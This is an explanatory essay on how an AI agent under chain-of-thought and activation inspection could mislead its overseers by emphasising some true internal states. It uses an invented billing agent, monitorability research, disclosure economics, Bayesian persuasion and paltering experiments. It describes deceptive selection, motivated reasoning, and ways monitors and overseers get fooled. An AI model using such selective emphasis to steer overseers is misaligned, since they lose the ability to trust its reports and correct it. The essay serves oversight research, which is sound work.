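# How an AI system whose reasoning is inspected can steer its overseers with true internal states

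## What it means to mislead with true internal states

Companies that build AI systems, and the public institutes that test them, now decide whether to trust a system partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts and using tools to examine the numbers inside its network. One way this inspection can fail is selective transparency, in which the system shows real internal states but the selection misleads or steers the reader. Even if every sentence in the record is true and every tool works, the reader still misunderstands the system, because the states that stood out had little effect on what it did.

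An invented case makes this easier to follow. A company gives an AI agent access to its billing software, and the agent decides to replace the code that retries failed card payments. Five considerations bear on the decision. Suppose, unrealistically, that someone could put a number on how much each one counted:

| Consideration | Weight in the decision | Share of the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
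| The change closes the ticket tonight | 60% | 5% |
| The new code passes the tests | 15% | 15% |
| The new code runs faster | 10% | 10% |
| Card details stay encrypted | 10% | 60% |
| Some older accounts may pay twice (counts against) | 5% | 10% |

The overseer is the person or organisation that decides whether to trust, stop or correct an AI system, in this case the company's head of engineering. She has no time to follow the agent line by line, so she relies first on a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's actions, reasoning or both and flags problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as now common. The monitor mainly reads the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it acts or answers.

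Other tools work on activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations, such as "this is about customer data". A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, and its developers train it so that the activation can be rebuilt from the description. A readout is whatever an inspection tool gives its reader, and salience is how prominent a consideration is in a readout. The right-hand column of the table shows salience, which need not match the column beside it.

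The head of engineering opens the chain of thought, finds a long and sensible discussion of encryption, and concludes that the agent is careful to protect customers. She lets it ship the next change without review. The agent did think about encryption, and that thinking had some influence on its decision. A probe for customer data would have fired, correctly. But she is wrong about the agent's main motive, which was to close the ticket, and she will find that out when closing a ticket conflicts with protecting a customer.

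### From internal state to belief

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a chain that runs from the model's internal computation, through the reasoning and output it produces, to a monitor's verdict. Oversight adds one more link, from the verdict to what the overseer believes. Each link can fail on its own.

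Any readout of a model's internal state leaves things out. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out that it should, because a chain of thought that recorded every influence would be a transcript of the whole computation. They ask that it name the key influences. They tested this on a hard medical-diagnosis task by comparing how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. If the model is right in 50 of 100 runs with the fact and 40 of 100 without it, then the fact influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned the influence of either.

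Those figures come only from cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning first, so the reasoning wasn't written to justify an answer the model had already reached. Bürger and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be necessary for one part of a task while another influence affects the answer without appearing in the text. For example, a model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. They concede that the full set of key influences in a real computation is neither observable nor well defined, which is why the middle column of the table above is fictional.

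Providers, as well as the agent, can select what overseers see. Some release a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and Li and colleagues note that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need, and make the remaining reasoning look more coherent than it was.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that readers can't easily understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor still gets the answer wrong. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues similarly divide a monitor's error into an information gap and an "elicitation error", meaning the mistakes the monitor would make even with perfect knowledge of the agent's output. They expected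 elicitation error to be the larger part for the models of early 2026.

Li and colleagues give an example of a monitor failing despite having all the relevant material. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade analyses of possible security flaws in code, and gave the jurors the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For the main model under study, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the model's analysis was that null characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. This analysis is coherent but wrong, because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted it unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it.

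The last link, from a monitor's verdict to the overseer's belief, gets less attention. A monitor checks something narrow, such as whether the agent handled card data unsafely, and "no" may be the right answer. The overseer then infers that the agent is careful in general. The more readers there are between her and the agent, the more her belief depends on their verdicts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

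### Hiding, inventing and selecting

In the example, the billing agent showed the head of engineering real states in misleading proportions. It could instead have hidden a state, by leaving the ticket out of every readout, or produced a false one, by writing that it had worried at length about the older accounts when it hadn't.

Researchers who study deception in language models make roughly the same distinctions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the mechanisms into omission, fabrication and pragmatic distortion, which uses technically true statements to mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Its examples of distortion in reasoning include arguments that play down counterevidence. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) gives an everyday example in which Bob asks where Jim is and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria, though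 she also watched him leave it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) observes a similar distinction in law, where perjury statutes can depend on literal falsehood, while other laws recognise that a statement with nothing false in it may mislead by omission or selective emphasis.

Selecting can be hard to distinguish from hiding, since every selection leaves something out. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would correct the reader's belief. If the agent had hidden the ticket, adding one sentence about it might be enough. In the example, that sentence already makes up 5% of the text, and the head of engineering overlooked it. Leaving something out also isn't always hiding it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, counts silence as concealment only when the agent knew the missing fact, the fact mattered, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding.

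Selection is also the mechanism researchers have tested least. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and related failures. All 50 test fabrication, 9 test omission, and 3 touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes it the main subject. Fabrication is tested more because it is easier to score. A tester can check a false claim against the facts, but to score an omission she has to specify what the model should have included, and to score a distortion she has to judge what a reader would infer.

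### Four conditions

Selective transparency in the strict sense requires four things:

1. The state is real and influences the decision.
2. The inspection tool reads it correctly.
3. The reader ends up misled or steered.
4. The selection exists because of its effect on the reader.

Detecting an internal state does not show that it influences what the model does. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify, from a model's activations, which reasoning steps its security analysis contained. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes might have picked up what the model was reading and nothing about how it decided. When the researchers removed the pattern that one probe relied on from the activations, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns.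 This is some evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict, though it is statistically borderline.

The reader is misled if she ends up with a false belief. She is steered if the readout leads her to a decision that a representative readout would not have supported, whether or not anyone can identify a false belief that contributed to it.

Selective transparency requires that the selection exist because of its effect, which distinguishes it from bad luck. Deliberate choice can meet this requirement, as when the agent predicts that talk of encryption will reassure the head of engineering and dwells on encryption for that reason. Shi and colleagues would call this strategic only with functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. The agent would also need some controllability, the ability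 to determine what its reasoning or activations show while it does a task.

Training can meet the same requirement without the agent making such a choice. Suppose that during training, reviewers approved changes more readily when the reasoning dwelt on security, and that approval raised the reward. Over many thousands of runs, the agent would come to dwell on security more often. By the time it reaches the billing code, it may have no representation of the head of engineering at all, but it still selects security considerations because reviewers responded to them during training.

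This usage comes from biology. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) summarises the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who defines deception as misinformation that a sender transmits systematically and that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The definition doesn't require intention, so it covers animals that have none. Misinformation here depends only on probabilities, so a true signal can count if it pushes the receiver's beliefs away from the facts. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) applies a similar definition to language models, also without requiring intention. However, under its definition the output must communicate the opposite of a truth available to the system, which fits a false statement better than a one-sided true one.

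The agent might dwell on encryption only because its training text is full of security advice, with no influence from any reader's approval. The state is real and the tool reads it correctly, but the head of engineering is still misled. This is ordinary bias, which meets only the first three conditions.

Biased (or motivated) reasoning, which weighs evidence in favour of a conclusion the agent is already driven towards, can fall on either side of that line. It also does a different kind of damage, because it distorts the weights the agent assigns. An agent driven to close the ticket may sincerely give the double charges a weight of 5% when they deserved 40%. Its chain of thought could then report every weight accurately and still leave the reader wrong about whether the change is safe. A monitor that sees such reasoning can perform worse than one that sees none. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*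 (Howe and Carroll, 2025) reports cases in which a monitor correctly flagged an answer that broke a written set of principles when it saw the answer alone, but passed the same answer when it also saw the reasoning.

Whether an agent selects what to report for an audience matters in practice, because a selection shaped by readers will tend to change with their concerns. If reviewers start to care about double charges, later versions of the agent will write more about them, even though double charges may carry no more weight in its decisions. Plain bias would not be expected to shift in this way. Researchers can partly test for this by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a point in a transcript, often with edited evidence, to see whether its behaviour changes. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be being tested, complicates these experiments because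 an agent that recognises a test may select what it reports to suit the tester.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

The present debate about how far overseers can rely on written reasoning began with a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. It argues that chains of thought give overseers an unusual opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information moves upward through the layers and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which the paper calls the necessity to think out loud. Models often think out loud on easier tasks too,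 but the paper considers this propensity less reliable.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* does not claim that the written reasoning is complete. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless-looking part of the reasoning. The paper argues that an incomplete record can still catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. It calls this opportunity fragile, partly because of training. Developers might directly reward reasoning for looking good, or human raters might see the reasoning and let it influence the ratings that feed into the reward. In the second case, the model could learn to choose which reasoning to write down to suit the raters, even though nobody intended this.

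The paper also noted that researchers had been using tests of faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability, and asked for monitorability to be measured directly. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what caused the decision. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing, including whether it misbehaves. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it in nearly those terms and counts actions and outputs among the evidence. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability therefore depends on who is reading and what else they can see.

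The jury that misjudged the security analyses shows why a monitor's failure can't be blamed on unfaithful reasoning without further evidence. Li and colleagues also ran a study in which the monitor succeeded. They told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and it switched its answer on 48 questions it had previously got right. A monitor sorted 22 selected cases into switched and unswitched without an error. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the influence inside the network failed, so the monitor's success didn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

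Monitorability may not last in its present form. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two imperfect proxies: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how far they can control its contents. The paper concludes from both that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor and colleagues, who test leading models at AISI before release, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

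Whether a misleading selection shows up depends on how a tester measures monitorability and faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures both. For monitorability, the experimenters change something that alters the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect that influence from the reasoning. The billing agent could easily pass such a test if the influence were encryption, which did affect its decision and takes up most of its reasoning. For faithfulness, an observer reads the reasoning on one task and predicts what the model will do on a similar one. If the head of engineering were given a second ticket, where the only way to finish tonight is to leave card details unencrypted for an hour, she would predict from what she has read that the agent will wait.

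## How a selection of true evidence misleads its reader

A more suspicious head of engineering would ask why the agent wrote so much about encryption and so little about anything else. Economists have studied this kind of suspicion in markets where sellers know more than buyers and are not allowed to lie but can leave things out. Under ideal conditions, the buyers' suspicion is enough to make sellers disclose everything.

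### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may put any true label on the box, or none. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first, which leads buyers to expect fewer apples in an unlabelled box, so sellers with slightly emptier boxes disclose too, and this continues until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent.

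Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. Because he can always reveal everything, he never gives a report that makes the buyer value the product below its worth on the full data. A buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so if she never undervalues a product, she never overvalues one either. She therefore values each product as she would if she had seen all the data.

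Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose, and under these conditions a law against lying is enough. If the same were true of AI agents, overseers would only need tools that never misread an internal state, and to be suspicious of anything an agent left out.

But the argument works only if facts are easy to communicate and check. Grossman's example of one that isn't is a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to appreciate. The buyer also has to know which facts the seller has. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, since his buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows.

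Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether the manager has a forecast.

In the apple example, suppose every number of apples is equally likely, only half the sellers have counted, and buyers can't tell which half. A seller who has counted 20 apples can stay silent and pass for one who never counted. Uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. In equilibrium, sellers who have counted more than about 41 apples label their boxes, and those who have counted fewer stay silent. Buyers pay for an unlabelled box as if it held 41, the true average for unlabelled boxes. Even if nine sellers in ten have counted, those with fewer than about 24 apples still gain by staying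 silent. Buyers are right on average, but they overpay sellers who hide low counts and, on average, underpay honest sellers who never counted.

An overseer reading a chain of thought is usually in the position of Dye's investors. If the billing agent's reasoning never mentions refunds, the head of engineering can't tell whether the agent considered refunds and left them out or never thought of them.

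### What three favourable facts are worth

Suppose the head of engineering has to judge whether a change is safe or harmful, and thinks the two equally likely. Ten considerations bear on the decision, and each independently favours the change with probability 0.6 if it is safe and 0.4 if it is harmful. She sees three of the ten, all of them true and all favouring the change. How confident should she be that the change is safe?

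| How she came to see these three | What she has learned | Belief that the change is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drew three at random | Three random considerations were all favourable | 77% |
| The agent had room for three and picked favourable ones | At least three of the ten are favourable | 54% |
| The agent could show all ten and showed every favourable one | Exactly three of the ten are favourable | 16% |

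If the considerations are drawn at random, each favourable one multiplies the odds of safety by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Three of them raise the odds from 1:1 to 3.375:1, a probability of 77%.

If the agent picked the three items because they were favourable, the overseer has learned only that it had at least three favourable items to pick from. That is true for 98.8% of safe changes and 83.3% of harmful ones. The ratio of those two numbers is 1.19, so the odds that the change is safe rise from 1:1 to 1.19:1, a probability of 54%.

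The last row shows Grossman's case, in which she knows that the agent could have shown more and assumes the other seven are unfavourable. Each of those seven divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves them at about 0.2:1, or a probability of 16%.

A reader who takes the agent's selection for a random one will be 77% confident that a change is safe when she sees the evidence for it, and this will happen with 83% of the harmful changes she sees. If she checks the three considerations, she'll find nothing wrong with any of them. The damage also grows with the amount of material the agent can choose from. If there were thirty considerations instead of ten, almost every change, safe or harmful, would have at least three in its favour, so seeing three should leave her only 50% confident. A reassuring extract from a long chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same extract from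 a short one.

She may not know how the agent made its selection. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that the agent picked the three considerations or drew them at random. The correct figure is then 57%, rather than the midpoint between 77% and 54%, because three favourable considerations in a row are much more likely if the agent picked them. Seeing them is therefore evidence that it did.

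Milgrom also models a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen. She isn't fooled, but her suspicion no longer makes him reveal the rest. Overseers have this problem whenever they don't have time to read a whole chain of thought.

### Persuading a reader who knows the rules

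*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls what a reader finds out can steer her even when she knows exactly how the evidence reaches her.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full results. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100.

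The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, which returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get that result. The judge knows that a "guilty" result is right only half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

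Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt average to her initial estimate of 30%. They do, since she is certain of innocence in 40 cases out of 100 and puts the probability of guilt at 50% in the other 60. The prosecutor gains because she convicts at 50%, and he makes her exactly that confident in those 60 cases. The investigation doesn't improve her accuracy, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without it.

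An overseer who approves or rejects changes also decides at a threshold. Suppose 30% of an agent's changes are safe and the head of engineering ships anything at least 50% likely to be safe. If the agent's reasoning looks reassuring for every safe change and for three in seven of the harmful ones, she would ship 60 changes in 100, half of them harmful. If she required a 90% likelihood of safety, the same kind of steering could get her to ship only about 33, about three of them harmful. A stricter threshold therefore helps even if she can't change what the agent shows.

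The result depends on the prosecutor committing to an investigation before he knows its outcome, and being unable to distort that outcome afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because the prosecutor could withhold findings so long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he does show. They see reasonable approximations of this commitment in clinical trials, which researchers have to register before enrolling patients, and in schools that commit to coarse grades even though they know every student's marks.

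An AI model's fixed weights, the numbers that training leaves in its network, may partly supply this commitment. After deployment, the same weights process every case and, apart from some randomness, determine what each readout will show. An agent with fixed weights can't rewrite its rule when it gets a bad case, much as a school can't invent a new grade for a favourite student.

A fixed rule can still produce opportunistic choices. The weights might implement a rule such as "look at this case and this reader, then dwell on whatever will reassure her". A salesman's brain also hardly changes during a sale, but he can still adapt what he emphasizes to the customer.

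The judge also knows how the investigation works, but nobody can yet determine an agent's selection rule from its weights. The head of engineering would have to estimate it by running the agent on many changes whose safety she already knows and counting how often harmful ones come with reassuring reasoning. She would then be in roughly the judge's position, well informed but still open to steering. Her estimate holds only if the agent selects the same way in tests as in real use, and evaluation awareness makes that doubtful.

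*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models commitment that holds only some of the time. In its example, a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants, and the firm reading it can't tell which. Suppose the prosecutor's commitment is similarly weak, so that in some share of cases he can ignore the investigation and write "guilty". If that share is at most three in seven, about 43%, he can still get his 60 convictions by making the real investigations stricter. Above that, a judge who knows the share convicts nobody, because too many of the people reported guilty are innocent.

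That collapse protects only a reader who knows how unreliable the reports are. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor could not gain more from any other form of communication, but their bound assumes a rational judge who knows the rules. In the ten-consideration example, a reader who mistakes picked evidence for a random draw sees three favourable considerations for 91% of all changes, and each time she is 77% confident that the change is safe. Her average confidence is therefore at least 70%, although only half the changes are safe.

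### Experiments with true but misleading statements

These models assume that readers make a correction that real readers may not make. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) ran experiments on negotiators who palter, meaning that they mislead with true statements.

In one experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land in a face-to-face negotiation. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyers, played by trained actors, always intended commercial development. The researchers prompted each seller to ask directly whether that was the plan. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and the rest paltered, for example by saying they had only ever developed residential property.

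| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, and the differences between those two rows are not statistically significant. The sellers who heard the misleading truth had asked the right question and received a true answer. Immediately afterwards, they trusted the buyers who had misled them as much as other sellers trusted the honest buyers. Their trust fell only when the researchers revealed the buyers' real plans.

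People also seem to prefer misleading with true statements to lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. Each participant could tell the truth, with a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus, or mislead the buyer. For one group, misleading meant claiming that the car had never had problems, which gave an 80% chance. For the other, it meant replying truthfully that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather, which gave a 60% chance. In the first group 55% chose to mislead, and in the second 71% did, even though they were less likely to earn the bonus.

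In a further experiment, participants held 98 online negotiations over land, with some buyers told to palter (mislead with true statements) and others told to answer honestly. Buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more when they reached a deal, but 15% of their negotiations ended without one, against 2% for the honest group. With those failures included, paltering brought no advantage. The buyers who were told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. People who mislead in this way can feel fairly honest, so asking them whether they were honest may not reveal much.

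Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Artful Paltering*, also co-authored four retracted papers in which the research-methods blog Data Colada has presented evidence of data tampering. Gino sued the bloggers. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for the paltering paper. In it, three of the other four authors report that Gino collected none of the data for the experiments described here, and the fourth doesn't know. The three do report that Gino was involved in a pilot survey of executives, but none of the figures here come from that survey.

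The land experiment is informative because it recorded what the sellers believed, whereas tests of language models have often judged only the statement. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) criticises four existing measures of deception for relying on whether an utterance is false or looks misleading, and proposes one based on how the utterance changes the listener's beliefs. A measure that counted only false statements would have scored the palterers as honest.

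In the most direct experiment on AI systems, the reader was a language model. Starace's doctoral dissertation, *Which Truths to Tell* (2026), placed language-model agents in a text-based dungeon game. Each agent had one of 36 profiles, which combined nine belief systems from Dungeons & Dragons with four motivations: wealth, caution, exploration and efficiency. A second system watched each agent's behavior, inferred its profile and tried to steer it into acting against its beliefs and motivations. Across 2,880 games, the rate of high performance fell from 71.6% without this interference to 57.8% with it. True statements with strategic emphasis accounted for 88.5% of the successful deceptions, and fabricated claims for 10.5%.

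A fact-checker would therefore have missed nearly nine in ten of the deceptions that worked. This doesn't mean that true statements work better than false ones, since the system may have tried them more often. *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents* (Starace and Soule, 2026) reports that the harm fell mainly on agents with certain profiles. The deceiver mostly exploited an agent's motivation, which it could identify at least 98% of the time, while it could identify the agent's belief system no more than 49% of the time. A deceiver may therefore not need to know much about its reader beyond what the reader wants.

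Starace designed that system to deceive, but in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. They put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into a simulation about gathering resources. Among agents whose goals were fully aligned with one another, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competitors.

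### How an inspected agent differs from a salesman

When a salesman declines to answer, Grossman's buyers assume bad news. An agent under inspection can't stay completely silent, because its network computes activations whether or not anyone looks at them, and on hard tasks it has to write out some of its reasoning. It can only be silent about particular topics while writing a lot about others, so a reader has to think of a topic before she can notice that it is missing. She also can't treat every unmentioned topic as bad news, because there is no end to them. If developers trained agents to avoid such suspicion, the agents would probably mention everything in their reasoning, and a reader with limited time would again depend on what stood out.

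Activations do offer information that Dye's investors lacked. If a probe could reliably detect that the agent had considered double charges, the absence of double charges from the written reasoning would start to count as evidence, because the head of engineering would know that the agent had the thought and didn't write it down.

The overseer also picks the questions, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses the investigation. They note that a surprise witness would spoil the prosecutor's plan, since he would have to report testimony he never asked for. An overseer can do the same at any time by running a new test, which is why questions chosen by the reader can serve as a safeguard. The land sellers asked the right question and were still misled, but their buyers could compose a reply, and a probe reads activations without asking the agent for one. However, a probe detects only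 what someone built it to detect. If the written reasoning has convinced the head of engineering that encryption is what matters, she may never commission a probe for anything else.

The comparison with a salesman is weakest on what the evidence is used for. He can praise a car's smooth ride without affecting the car or what he knows about it. A reasoning model thinks in the text that its overseer reads, so writing a long passage about encryption may make it more careful about encryption, and an agent could possibly form a real concern because someone will read about it. Selection can also hurt the model's performance. When a task requires written reasoning, padding the text for a reader leaves less room for the work, and leaving out a necessary step can ruin the answer.

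Leaving a step out of the written reasoning hurts the model's performance only if that step has to pass through the text. The model can omit an influence that can bypass the text, such as the patient's sex in the diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues, without performing any worse.

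## Having a real belief or intention because it will be read

An agent can choose which of its existing states to show, but it might also acquire a new state because of who will read it. Philosophers have explored this possibility since the early 1980s, mostly through imaginary agents whose intentions other people can see. Psychologists and economists have similarly asked whether real people come to believe things because those beliefs will help them persuade others.

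### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight, a brain scanner that you know is accurate checks whether you have the intention. If you do, the money reaches your account by morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind and keep the money.

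This is harder than it sounds. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking the toxin won't change that but will make you ill. If you plan to take the money and skip the toxin, you don't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect no intention. Telling yourself firmly that you will drink it doesn't help. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, making yourself forget the relevant facts, or signing away your fortune if you fail to drink.

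Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for acting. The million dollars is an excellent reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. Philosophers often call this a "state-given" reason, as *Reasons to Intend* explains, because the benefit comes from being in the state. Kavka compares intention with belief. If someone offered you money to believe that it was raining, you would want to believe it, but the offer would give you no evidence of rain.

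*On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) examines what is probably the most popular reply to the puzzle. Its defenders accept that a person cannot intend to do something she considers senseless, but they deny that drinking the toxin is senseless. People sometimes act for reasons that lie in the past, as when they keep a promise. On this view, if it was rational to form an intention, and everything has turned out as you expected, then it is rational to carry the intention out. You can see tonight that drinking the toxin will be rational tomorrow, so you can intend to do it.

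The philosopher David Gauthier defends this reply by comparing whole courses of action. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks gets a million dollars and a day of illness, which is better than never forming the intention and getting neither. Levy objects that making yourself irrational can benefit you without making the irrational act rational when the time comes. Another defence treats the intention as a promise to yourself. Levy answers that a promise you made only to get rich creates at most a practical obligation, which is outweighed by your practical interest in avoiding a day of pain.

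Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's answer and questions Kavka's conclusions. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes continuing disagreement about which limits on intention the puzzle reveals. But Kavka and Gauthier agree that you can't intend to drink the toxin just because you want the prize, and that you also have to see some point in drinking it.

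Kavka's scanner never makes mistakes. Wapner (2024) considers a fallible one, which tests whether someone is telling the truth about her intention, and reports estimates that present lie detection is 70 to 80% accurate. At 75% accuracy, someone who falsely claims that she intends to drink the toxin has a 25% chance of the million, worth $250,000 on average, while someone who really intends to drink it has a 75% chance, worth $750,000. The advantage of a real intention over a faked one shrinks as the scanner becomes less accurate.

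### When a visible disposition to cooperate pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asks what kind of agent it is best to be when others can partly see what kind you are. According to Esmaeili's *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021), Gauthier starts from Hobbes's "Foole", who sees no reason to keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it.

Suppose two merchants agree to swap goods by post. Each values her own goods at 3 and the other's at 6. If both send their goods, each ends up with 6, and if neither does, each keeps 3. If only one cheats by sending nothing, she ends up with 9 and the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each merchant gains by sending nothing whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both send than if neither does.

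Gauthier compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser", or opportunist, does whatever benefits him most at the time, so he never sends his goods. A "constrained maximiser", or cooperator, sends her goods if she expects the other merchant to do the same, even though keeping them would benefit her more. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) sets out Gauthier's argument for the case in which everyone can see everyone else's disposition. An opportunist always gets 3, because the others can see his disposition and send him nothing. A cooperator gets 6 when she meets another cooperator and 3 when she meets an opportunist, so she does better than an opportunist as long as there are other cooperators to meet.

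Real people are at best "translucent", in Gauthier's term, meaning that others can read them imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public. For translucent agents, whether cooperation pays depends on how often readers get it right:

- r is the share of cooperators in the population.
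- p is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and trade.
- q is the chance that a cooperator who meets an opportunist takes him for a cooperator, while he reads her correctly. She sends her goods and he keeps his.
- t, c, d and s are the payoffs from cheating, trading, not trading and being the victim, here 9, 6, 3 and 0.

In every other meeting, nobody sends anything and both merchants get d. A cooperator gains c − d whenever she trades and loses d − s whenever someone cheats her, while an opportunist gains t − d whenever he cheats someone. On average they receive:

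Cooperator: d + rp(c − d) − (1 − r)q(d − s)

Opportunist: d + rq(t − d)

The cooperator does better if her average is higher. Rearranging gives the condition:

p/q > (t − d)/(c − d) + [(1 − r)/r] × [(d − s)/(c − d)]

With the merchants' numbers, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r. If half the population are cooperators, this equals 3, so cooperators must recognise each other more than three times as often as opportunists fool them. Suppose cooperators recognise each other 60% of the time:

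| How often opportunists fool cooperators (q) | Cooperator's average | Opportunist's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 3.30 |
| 20% | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 30% | 3.45 | 3.90 |

If only one merchant in ten is a cooperator, p has to be more than 11 times q. Even if nearly everyone cooperates, p has to be more than twice q, because an opportunist gains 6 by cheating a cooperator, while a cooperator gains only 3 from an honest trade. Being readable therefore rewards real trustworthiness, but only if readers rarely mistake an opportunist for a cooperator.

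Even merchants who can read each other perfectly may fail to trade. Mintoff points out that if each will send only if she expects the other to send, both may wait forever. One way to avoid this is for each to respond to a feature of the other's character, such as her readiness to return a favour once someone else has gone first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Peter Danielson modelled agents as computer programs that can read and run one another. Some pairs get stuck in endless loops, but Danielson built an approximation of Gauthier's cooperator that cooperates with copies of itself. Another of his programs also cooperates with its copies, but cheats any program that it finds will cooperate unconditionally.

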